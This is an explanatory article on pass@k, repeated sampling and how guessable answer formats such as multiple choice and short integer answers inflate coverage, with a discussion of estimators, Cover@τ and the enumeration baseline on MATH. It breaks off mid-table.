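# Repeated sampling and pass@k on guessable and checkable answers

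## What pass@k measures and why the answer format matters

Repeated sampling means running a language model many times on the same problem and collecting the attempts. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same problem therefore usually differ, and a model that fails on its first run may succeed on its fortieth. A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. When it is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising it makes less likely tokens more common.

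Pass@k, the usual score for repeated sampling, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem passes a verifier, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. At k = 1, it is plain accuracy. A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a comparison with a stored correct answer, a suite of software tests, a proof checker, or another model acting as judge. Researchers also call pass@k "coverage", meaning the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, mostly when they plot it against k.

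Luck and skill can both raise a model's pass@k, and how much luck helps depends on the kind of answer a problem requires. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. They tested Pythia-160M, a very small model by current standards, on MATH, a set of mathematics problems with short final answers. It solved 0.27% of the problems on a single attempt and 57% within 10,000. On CodeContests, where the answer is a whole computer program, every Pythia model they tested, including one 75 times larger, solved no problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training, which may well be right. But a weak model is also much more likely to guess a short number than a working program, and the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

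### From program synthesis to mathematics

Pass@k began in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that translated pseudocode, an informal line-by-line description of a program, into C++. The paper reports a "success rate at B", the fraction of test examples for which the system produced an acceptable program within B trials. Each trial consisted of compiling a candidate program and running it on some public test cases. The most likely translation succeeded about a quarter of the time, and allowing 100 trials raised the success rate to 44.7%.

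This differed slightly from today's pass@k. The system searched combinations of candidate lines from most to least probable and skipped those it had already tried, so its trials were not independent draws. It also had to submit one final program, and only that program was run on a further set of hidden tests.

The modern form of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Chen and colleagues credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues and applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each (a unit test runs code on a chosen input and checks the output). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues used tests because comparing a program with a reference solution works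 badly. So many different programs do the same job that no textual comparison can allow for them all.

The people who shaped pass@k worked with long, varied, executable answers, so lucky guesses were not much of a worry. That changed when others applied the metric to mathematics problems with a final number. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended it from code to every task with an automatic check, to find out what a model can solve at all. They argued that a model can hardly pass all the tests for a coding problem by guessing, but that in mathematics a faulty chain of thought (the written reasoning before the final answer) may still reach the correct number, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with k. To address this, they read a subset of the reasoning by hand.

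### The formula and its estimator

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given problem passes. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the benchmark score is the average of this over the problems.

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. With 10 samples, the chances of at least one pass are practically 100%, 84% and 5%, and the average is 63%. With 100 samples, the first two problems are both at practically 100% and the hardest reaches 39%, which raises the average to 80%. Most of the late growth in a coverage curve comes from problems where a correct attempt is rare.

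The averaging has to come after the formula. Put the mean success rate of 36% straight into it and pass@10 comes out at 99% instead of 63%. What matters is how the success rates spread over the problems. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give a clean pair of cases: a model that solves every problem half the time, and a model that always solves half the problems and never the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 5 the first is at 97% and the second is still at 50%, where it will stay forever. (Dragoi and colleagues propose a companion score, Cover@τ, that counts only problems solved in at least a fraction τ of the attempts.)

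If p is above zero, however small, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. Brown and colleagues also point out that a model that gives every possible text some nonzero probability would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. High coverage at an enormous k is therefore a weak finding. It is more useful to measure how fast coverage rises at values of k that people could actually run.

Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate it. The standard method is to draw N attempts, with N at least as large as k, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

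1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the N, without putting any back, are all failures. Take N = 10 attempts, of which c = 2 pass, and k = 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts and C(8, 5) = 56 ways to pick five failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

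A more obvious estimate puts the observed success rate, 2/10, into the population formula, which gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is too low on average. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, an observed rate that is too low lowers the estimate more than an equally large error upward raises it. If the true p is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.67. Over many repetitions with ten attempts each, the shortcut averages 0.59, while the estimator with the binomial coefficients averages exactly 0.67. On a single set of ten attempts, either one can miss, as 0.78 does here. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when N is more than five times k, and that a lab using the shortcut can make its results look better by drawing more samples.

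The proof holds only if the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code-writing agents that shares its main title with one by Dragoi and colleagues, reports that some evaluators break this condition. They take one submitted program, set N to the number of test cases it faces and c to the number it passes, and then apply the formula. The result is not pass@k, because the test cases of one program are not separate attempts at the problem.

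Pass@k estimates need care when k is close to N, the number of attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) follows the common practice of drawing 256 attempts per problem and reporting k up to 256. At k = N, the estimator returns 1 for a problem if any attempt passed and 0 otherwise, so a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 will score 0 in 37% of such runs. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues address this shortage of data by pooling information across a benchmark's problems, which requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed.

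Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied attempts, which help when only one has to be right. A coverage curve therefore describes a model at a particular temperature.

### What a pure guesser scores

Now replace the model with something that doesn't read the problem. Suppose there are m possible answers, all equally likely to be correct, and each attempt picks one of them at random. The guess rate, meaning the probability that a single attempt without valid reasoning passes anyway, is 1/m. The guesser's coverage is

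1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Answer space | Attempts (k) | Coverage, independent guesses | Coverage, guesses without repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 10 | 94% | 100% |
| Ten options | 16 | 81% | 100% |
| Integers 0 to 999 | 256 | 23% | 26% |
| Integers 0 to 999 | 1,024 | 64% | 100% |

When k is much smaller than m, the guesser's coverage is roughly k/m, which is close to zero. When k equals m, the guesser covers about 63% of the problems, or slightly more when m is small. The budgets in the table are realistic, since Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 times on some benchmarks.

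The last column is higher because independent guesses repeat. In 1,024 draws from a thousand integers, a guesser tries only about 641 different ones. A guesser that never repeats covers k/m of the answers and is certain to succeed once k reaches m. Language models sampled in the ordinary way can repeat answers, because each run has no access to the others. A system with access to its earlier attempts, like the search of Kulal and colleagues, could do better.

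The guessing floor explains why some researchers remove multiple-choice items before computing pass@k. *ProxyThinker* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images, kept only the free-answer problems of the MathVision benchmark for this reason, which left 114. The floor also affects how much a researcher can conclude from a score. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, treats pass@8 on final answers as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists anywhere in a model's output distribution. Random guessing gives a pass@8 of only 0.8% when answers are integers from 0 to 999, so luck is unlikely to undermine that inference, but it gives 90% when there are four options, which makes the inference worthless.

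The table is only a first approximation, though, because neither real answers nor real guesses are uniform. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, observed that the answers in standard benchmarks cluster on a fairly small set of common ones. Whether that helps a guesser depends on how it guesses. Write a_j for the share of problems whose correct answer is j, and g_j for the probability that the guesser writes j. Expected coverage is then the sum over all j of

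a_j × [1 − (1 − g_j)^k].

If the guesses are uniform, the bracket is the same for every j, so a skewed answer distribution makes no difference. If the guesses lean toward the same answers as the key, the guesser gains at small k. Suppose there are ten possible answers, one of which is correct for 40% of the problems, while the other nine share the rest equally. A guesser that samples answers at exactly these frequencies is right 20% of the time with a single guess, twice the uniform rate. At k = 5 it reaches 54%, against 41% for uniform guessing. By k = 16 the advantage is gone (80% against 81%), because the guesser keeps repeating the most common answer and tries the rare ones too seldom. Submitting the five most common answers once each would give 67%. The enumeration baseline applies this idea by measuring the coverage reached by working down a list of common answers without reading the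 problem.

Exams for people show the same effect. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) analyzes Vietnamese school-leaving exams. In every subject except English, these exams have a part where each question asks whether each of four statements is true or false. A candidate who repeats the same sequence of four answers for every question in that part beats independent guessing on 18 exams, because true and false answers are not equally common.

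A model can also rule out some options without solving the problem. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a model that picks the right option because it is the least implausible one. If a model can rule out two of four options, ten random guesses between the remaining two will include the correct answer 99.9% of the time. The paper proposes pooling the options of several questions. Pooling five four-option questions gives each question 20 candidate answers, which would lower the success rate of blind guessing at k = 10 from 94% to 40% without changing the questions or their correct answers.

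### Guessable and checkable are different properties

Discussions of repeated sampling often confuse whether an attempt can hit the correct answer by luck with whether anyone can tell that an answer is correct without already knowing the correct one. A problem's answer can be guessable, checkable, both or neither.

| | Needs an answer key | Checkable from the problem alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to guess** | A multiple-choice item | A small factor of a number |
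| **Practically impossible to guess** | A very large integer | A formal proof |

An answer key is the stored correct answer that an evaluator compares each attempt to. A self-certifying answer is one that anyone can check using the problem statement alone.

Multiple-choice questions are the worst case because their answers are both easy to guess and hard to check. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a bare letter such as "B" gives a reader no way to confirm it.

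A very large integer is practically impossible to guess, but checking it still depends on an answer key. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses the sum of two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Without a key, someone can check a proposed sum only by redoing the addition. Addition is easy, but when the integer is the result of a long mathematical argument, redoing the work means solving the problem.

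The small-factor task is to find a divisor of 8,051 other than 1 and itself. If one exists, at least one of the 24 primes up to 89 must divide 8,051. Guessing among these primes at random finds the one that works, 83, within 64 attempts with probability 93%. But each guess can also be checked with a single division. Dividing 8,051 by 83 gives 97 with no remainder. Trying the 24 primes in turn is a legitimate algorithm called trial division. For a number with several hundred digits and only large factors, checking a guess still takes one division, but guessing is hopeless, so the same kind of task can belong in either row of the table.

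A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a small program can check every step. Such a proof is too long and precise to guess, and the program can check it without an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) relies on these properties to build a benchmark from 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved when they were chosen. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. If the benchmark had asked only "true or false?", random guessing would have scored around 50% on the first attempt and nearly 100% within ten attempts, and no evaluator could have known which answers were right. With proofs required, the best of the five AI systems tested scored 3% and the other four scored 0%.

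The answer format is partly up to whoever sets the problem. Whether a large number is prime can be guessed with a coin flip. But the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that one can also produce a certificate of primality, extra data that takes a lot of computation to find but lets anyone confirm the result quickly. Asking for the certificate moves the question from the most guessable part of the table to the least guessable. This isn't always possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that often only one side of a statement can be checked this way, because a computer can confirm that a given object has the desired properties but not a bare claim that no such object exists.

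The two properties also determine how useful a lucky guess is. Suppose a model answers the factoring problem with 83 for no reason. The problem is still solved, because 83 divides 8,051 however the model arrived at it. Now suppose the model answers a multiple-choice question with B for no reason, and the answer key also has B. The guess matches the key, but the knowledge that B is correct came entirely from the person who wrote the key. The guess would not help a student who had the same question and no key.

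A lucky solution is still poor evidence of a model's ability. A model that finds the factor 83 by chance hasn't shown any skill in number theory, and a random-number generator would score well on a benchmark full of small factors. *Keep Guessing?* raises a related worry about training, which is that developers who train on attempts with correct final answers may reward solutions that are "right for the wrong reasons". Formal proofs mostly avoid this problem because the checker checks the reasoning itself.

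Software tests don't fit neatly into the table. They don't require a reference program, and they are usually hard to pass by luck. But someone has to write them, and a wrong program sometimes passes (a false positive).

### An upper limit or the performance itself

Beyond what coverage shows about a model, a person who wants to use the model needs to know how many of the correct attempts they could identify.

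Someone who has k attempts at a new problem and must settle on one can be right only if at least one attempt is correct, so their success rate can't exceed coverage, and it can be much lower. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time, but the guesses carry no information about which option is right, so someone choosing among them will be right 25% of the time however they choose. Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an oracle with prior knowledge of the tests choose the best sample. When answers are graded against a key, the key serves as that oracle, and the evaluator has it while the user doesn't. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such a key "privileged information" and points out that no program can verify the answer to a competition problem without it.

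Brown and colleagues compared coverage with the accuracy a user could obtain without the answer key. On 128 problems from MATH, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, by more than 15 points, from 82.9% to 98.44%. To choose an answer without the key, they tried majority voting (taking the most frequent final answer) and a reward model (a second model that scores attempts). The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

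If a verifier is sound and practical to run k times, the user can check every attempt and keep whatever passes, so coverage equals the success rate. Brown and colleagues interpret their results this way in domains with automatic checks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, an open model fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

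However, a correct sample is usable only if the person with the problem can identify it, and with code that isn't always possible. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, which should return one suggestion from a programmer's description before any tests exist. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single sample and 77.5% when the unit tests chose among 100. Choosing the sample whose tokens were, on average, most probable under the model solved 44.5%. The 77.5% figure therefore describes performance for a programmer who wrote the tests first, but is only an upper limit for one who didn't, as it is for mathematics answers checked against a key.

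*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses a metric called n@k, the percentage of problems solved when a system generates k samples but submits only n of them. Programming contests judge entries on hidden tests and penalize wrong submissions, so a contestant can't use the judge to sort through thousands of programs. The system must likewise choose its n submissions using only information a contestant would have, such as the example tests printed in the problem. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system may submit every sample, and Li and colleagues call it an upper bound. Their headline result is 34.2% of unseen contest problems solved with at most ten submissions per problem.

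## Multiple choice and other short lists of answers

Guessing at random, without reading the question, gives the right answer at least once in ten attempts on 94% of four-option questions. Language models do much worse than this on two well-known multiple-choice benchmarks.

### Real models against the guessing curve

GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and at least one attempt was correct on 81.0% of the questions.

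SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge in fields from aquaculture to mathematics. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 80 times on each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions, at the highest reasoning setting. According to *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), which analyzes the same attempts, 3,203 of these questions have ten options and the rest have four to nine. A single attempt was right 45.03% of the time, and coverage at 80 attempts was 81.94%.

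| | Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond | gpt-oss on SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 4 | mostly 10 |
| Attempts per question | 100 | 80 |
| Model's coverage | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Blind guesser's coverage, same number of attempts | practically 100% | 99.98% |
| Attempts a blind guesser needs to match the model | 6 | 17 |

On average, a blind guesser with 80 attempts would miss less than one of the 3,600 SuperGPQA questions. The model missed 650. It fell behind because its attempts resemble each other: if nearly all of its probability sits on one wrong option, the next 80 attempts will mostly return that option again. (Some of the 650 may also have a wrong answer key, which a good model would fail to match every time.)

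So coverage on multiple choice rises when a model's answers vary more, whether or not the model is better at solving the questions. For example, if neither of two models can solve a four-option question, one that always picks the same wrong option scores zero at every k, while one that picks evenly among the options scores as well as random guessing.

Guessing can reverse a comparison between models. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) plots pass@k on GPQA Diamond for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 27.8% to 39.9%, but the trained model's pass@k is clearly lower than the untrained model's even at fairly small k. The paper attributes this to a loss of diversity, which is probably correct. But 27.8% is barely above chance, and random guessing would reach 99% at k = 16, so the untrained model's higher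 curve on this benchmark is not evidence that it can solve more of the questions.

On the Chinese reasoning questions in *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, the small model Llama-3.1-8B overtook GPT-5 within five attempts. Llama rose from 37.9% at k = 1 to 65.2% at k = 5, while GPT-5 rose from 57.7% to 63.4%. GPT-5's five attempts were all correct or all incorrect on 88.6% of the items, compared with 43.6% for Llama. Llama's higher score at k = 5 probably doesn't mean that it knows more about industry.

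The scores that don't depend on an oracle are more reliable. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap*, majority voting over Llama's 100 attempts was right on 47.4% of the GPQA questions, and the paper's own method, which combines the scores of several imperfect verifiers, was right on 72.1%. Each method had to choose one option per question, so random guessing would score 25%. The paper treats the 81.0% as the ceiling for any selection method, but that figure depends partly on how much Llama's answers vary.

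### Leaving the questions out

Some researchers avoid the problem by computing pass@k only on other benchmarks. *INFUSER*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), describes a training method in which one copy of a model writes questions from textbook passages and another copy learns to answer them. They report single-attempt accuracy on GPQA Diamond and SuperGPQA, but leave pure multiple-choice benchmarks out of their pass@k curves. They argue that a model can raise its score on such tasks by sampling many guesses, so the curve shows "random-choice coverage rather than reasoning diversity". Their curves run to k = 128, where random guessing would score almost 100% even on questions with ten options.

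*INFUSER* kept four mathematics benchmarks and BBEH, a general-reasoning benchmark whose answer space it describes as broad enough to suppress guessing. The trained model had a higher pass@k than the untrained one at every k on the mathematics benchmarks, but on BBEH the curves crossed at k = 4. *INFUSER* attributes the crossing to the trained model's more consistent and less varied outputs on general reasoning. However, it excludes only purely multiple-choice benchmarks, and enough guessable items in a mixed benchmark could produce the same early crossing. Separate curves for items with short and long answer lists would help distinguish these explanations.

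Guessing can affect pass@k even when the list of possible answers is much longer than ten. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that on AIME 2025, a competition with whole-number answers below 1,000, the advantage from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 points at k = 128. The paper attributes this to the limited answer space. That can only partly explain the drop, because 128 uniform guesses among a thousand integers include the right one just 12% of the time. The models' guesses would have to be much more likely to be right than uniform ones, or both models had few problems left on which to improve. The competition has 30 problems, so 1.2 points is less than half a problem.

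An earlier paper from the same project, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), avoided the difficulty by extending its comparison to 1,024 attempts only on programming problems, where correct answers are hard to guess. The trained model kept a lead of about 10 points throughout.

Leaving out multiple-choice questions would exclude much of what benchmarks test in science and medicine. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* proposes keeping the questions and pooling the options of several of them. Pooling lowers the score of a model that was ruling out bad options, but not of one that recognizes the correct answers, provided that no borrowed option also answers the question. The paper calls the difference between a model's scores before and after pooling the "elimination credit".

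### Thirty answers and 8,192 attempts

Problems that are not multiple choice can also have a short list of possible answers. OMEGA is a collection of mathematics problems that programs generate from templates. Dragoi and colleagues used its probability task to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its answer. Their base model, the model before this training, was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

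The correct answers in the test set take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model reached a pass@k of 1, meaning it solved every problem at least once. A guesser drawing evenly from those 30 values would reach 97% within 100 attempts and 99% within 136. The model doesn't have the list, but a success rate of one in a thousand on every problem, far below the guesser's one in 30, is enough for 99.97% coverage at 8,192 attempts.

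The model may have guessed, or it may have reasoned correctly once in a thousand attempts on the hardest problems. The curve would look the same either way, so it doesn't show how many of the problems the model can solve by reasoning.

### Counting only reliable successes

Dragoi and colleagues propose a companion score, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which a model's success rate p_i is at least τ. Cover@0.2 is the share of problems that the model gets right in at least a fifth of its attempts, and Cover@0.8 raises that threshold to four fifths.

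They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. Start with one problem whose success rate is p. Its chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is zero at p = 0 and has slope k(1 − p)^(k−1). Adding up the slope from 0 to p gives the chance back:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral can run all the way to 1 if the integrand includes a factor that equals 1 when τ ≤ p and 0 otherwise. Now average both sides over the problems. The left side becomes pass@k. On the right, only the extra factor differs between problems, and its average at a given τ is the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ, which is Cover@τ. Therefore

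pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ.

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) form a probability distribution, Beta(1, k). At k = 1 they are equal at every threshold, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weights concentrate near zero. At k = 10, 89% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.2. At k = 100, 95% is below 0.03, and at k = 8,192, 96% is below 0.0004. In the limit, pass@k becomes the share of problems with any success rate above zero.

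The introduction to pass@k described two models. Model A is right half the time on every problem, while model B is always right on half of the problems and never right on the others. A's Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.5 and zero above it, and B's is 50% at every threshold above zero. The area under each curve is 0.5, which is also each model's pass@1. For any k above 1, A has the higher pass@k because pass@k then gives more weight to low thresholds, where A's curve is higher. Above τ = 0.5, B has the higher Cover@τ. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k must also be at least as high at every k, but this pair shows that the reverse doesn't follow.

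Which model is better depends on the format. On true-or-false questions, A does exactly as well as a coin.

On OMEGA, the change of metric makes a large difference to the base model's results. Dragoi and colleagues compared the base model with several trained versions on probability problems that differ from the training problems. Every model had a poor pass@1, but the base model clearly outperformed the trained ones with large budgets. It also did well on Cover@τ at thresholds below 0.01, as the formula implies, but its score had fallen sharply by τ = 0.025. If this harder test set also has about 30 answers, a model that guessed evenly among them would be right 3.3% of the time, so it would still have full coverage at τ = 0.025.

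The paper's numerical results average over five OMEGA tasks, including greatest common divisors and digit sums, again on problems unlike those in training. They also cover an integration task from Reasoning Gym, another collection of generated problems. GRPO is a common RLVR algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. KL-Cov adds a penalty meant to stop the model's outputs from becoming too uniform during training.

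| | OMEGA pass@1 | OMEGA Cover@0.2 | OMEGA Cover@0.8 | Integration pass@1 | Integration Cover@0.2 | Integration Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% | 49.67% | 55.67% | 39.67% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% | 59.66% | 66.00% | 48.67% |
| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% | 58.55% | 62.00% | 56.33% |

On the OMEGA average, these three models keep the same order in every column, but the gaps between them change a lot. From Cover@0.2 to Cover@0.8, KL-Cov keeps about 70% of its problems, GRPO about half, and the base model 7%. The base model is last of the three even at Cover@0.2, which requires only one success in five attempts, whereas it ranked first on the probability problems under pass@k at large k.

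On integration, GRPO leads on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, and KL-Cov leads on Cover@0.8. Guessing explains little of this change in ranking, because the answer is a formula, which is hard to guess. The Cover@τ results reflect a real difference in consistency between two models that can both do the task.

### Where the threshold has to sit

A blind guesser has a 25% success rate on every four-option question, so its Cover@0.2 is 100%. Cover@0.2 would therefore be misleading on GPQA Diamond, although it works for the probability task, which has 30 possible answers and where an even guesser is right 3.3% of the time. The threshold has to be above the guess rate, which depends on how many options the model can rule out. If it can eliminate two of the four, guessing between the others gives a 50% success rate, so Cover@0.8 is safer than Cover@0.2.

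The threshold also needs a margin, because researchers estimate success rates from a limited number of attempts. With ten attempts at each of the 198 GPQA questions, a blind guesser would answer about 15 questions correctly at least five times, and almost none at least eight times. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar calculation for questions with five options, where the chance of guessing right all ten times is one in ten million.

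Even a high threshold doesn't remove every kind of luck. If a model always answers B, and B is correct for a quarter of the questions, its Cover@τ is 25% at every threshold, including τ = 1. Repeating a question exposes guesses that vary between attempts, but not a guess that stays the same. Shuffling the options between attempts would expose this model, but not one that always picks the longest option. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that their metric looks only at final answers and doesn't examine the reasoning.

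Cover@0.2 can also discard useful successes. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and a reliable verifier is available. After 300 attempts, there is a 95% chance that the user has a correct solution and knows which one it is, but Cover@0.2 counts the problem as a failure. The integration task has such a verifier, because anyone can check a proposed integral by differentiating it. A user who does that has little reason to prefer KL-Cov for its Cover@0.8. GRPO solves 66% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, and 20 attempts at such a problem have at least a 98.8% chance of including a correct one. In the probability task, a user without the answer key has no comparable check, so discarding the rare successes is reasonable.

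### From one success to no failures

G-Pass@k, which Junnan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is closely related to Cover@τ. It is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts is correct, averaged over the problems. Hariri and colleagues describe it as part of a family of scores, each of which is the probability of at least t successes in k attempts, for t from 1 to k. Pass@k is the case t = 1, and pass^k is the case t = k, where every attempt has to be correct. For G-Pass@k, t is τ × k rounded up to the next whole number. The average of the scores over all t is again pass@1.

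A blind guesser's chance of passing a four-option question depends heavily on t, the number of successes required. At k = 16, the chance of at least one success is 99%, of at least eight 2.7%, and of sixteen about one in four billion. On SuperGPQA, gpt-oss had a pass@80 of 81.94% and a pass^80 of 9.47%. It was right every time on 341 questions, never on 650, and sometimes on the remaining 2,609, which pass@80 counts as successes and pass^80 counts as failures.

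Dragoi and colleagues independently developed their own version, Cover@τ, which uses each problem's success rate directly, so there is no separate k to choose. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure stability and looked at thresholds from 0.5 upward, while Cover@τ is also meant to show, at low thresholds, how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally.

Even the best current models don't always meet the strictest requirement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each had a family pass@4 of 100%, meaning it solved at least one prompt in every family. On family pass^4,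 which requires consistent success across a family, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

For the top models, independent errors would explain much of this drop. Four independent successes at 97% each have a joint probability of 89%, not far from the 85.8% that Kelly and colleagues observed. The errors must be spread thinly over many families, so these models can do the tasks but occasionally make mistakes. If all the errors had been in a few families that a model could never solve, its family pass^4 would have stayed near 97% and its family pass@4 would have dropped to about the same level. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

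The percentages apply to tasks that Kelly and colleagues selected because models had trouble with them. Each family started from a seed prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random sample of easy questions.

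## Common answers in MATH and in questions about entities

Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a sample of MATH problems on one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. This might suggest some hidden mathematical ability, since MATH is not multiple choice and its answer space is unlimited in principle.

By the guessing formula, a success rate of one in 10,000 per attempt gives a 63% chance of solving a problem at least once in 10,000 attempts. Guessing a random integer from 0 to 999 would be right ten times as often on any problem whose answer lies in that range. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona and colleagues measured how well guessing works on MATH and on a set of factual questions.

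### A list that ignores the question

For MATH, Yona and colleagues used the same 128 test problems as Brown and colleagues, along with the attempts that Brown's group had already collected from 13 models of the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families. They compared three ways of producing k answers to a problem, with k up to 1,000:

- k independent attempts by the model
- the k most frequent answers in the MATH training set, which are the same for every problem (the enumeration baseline)
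- a mixture of M attempts by the model, with M set to 1, 5 or 10, followed by the k − M most frequent training answers

The list of frequent answers begins 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 8, 0, 12, 10. Integers make up 85 of the first 100 entries, and most of the others are simple fractions such as 1/2 and 3/4. Just under half of the first 1,000 entries are integers. Yona and colleagues also tried a cruder list, the integers from 1 to k. The list of frequent answers outperformed it only from about k = 100, as the frequent answers began to include common fractions and negative numbers.

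With 1,000 entries, the frequency list contains the correct answer to 73% of the test problems. Pythia-160M covered 57% with 10,000 attempts.

### Normalized coverage

To separate a model's contribution from what the list achieves alone, Yona and colleagues rescale coverage:

normalized coverage = (C_model − C_list) / (1 − C_list),

where both coverages are at the same k. A model that solves everything scores 1, and a model that only matches the list scores 0. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, the model's coverage is 97%, so the result is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.24 / 0.27, or 0.89.

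All eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, have normalized coverage below zero. Pythia-160M's coverage is 57% at 10,000 attempts and can't be higher at 1,000, so its normalized coverage at k = 1,000 is at most (0.57 − 0.73) / 0.27 = −0.59.

When normalized coverage is positive, it is a lower bound on the share of problems with uncommon answers that the model solved. Llama-3-70B's coverage is 97%, and 73% of the problems have answers on the list. Even if it solved all of these, the other 24 points of coverage must come from the 27% of problems whose answers are not on the list, so it solved at least 89% of those.

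A negative score is harder to interpret. A model that gives the same answer every time and is right on 60% of the problems would still have 60% coverage at k = 1,000. Its normalized coverage would be −0.48, although it may never have guessed. Pythia-160M is not such a model, because its accuracy on a single attempt is close to zero.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones do far better on MATH. But the list's 73% doesn't depend on any model, so it still applies to any plot of coverage on these problems up to k = 1,000.

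### Ten attempts and then the list

The mixture tests a conjecture by Yona and colleagues that a model either "knows" an answer or can't do much better than informed guessing. If so, a few attempts should produce the answers the model "knows", and after that the list should do about as well as further attempts.

| Model | k | Coverage, k model attempts | Coverage, ten attempts and then the list |
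|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

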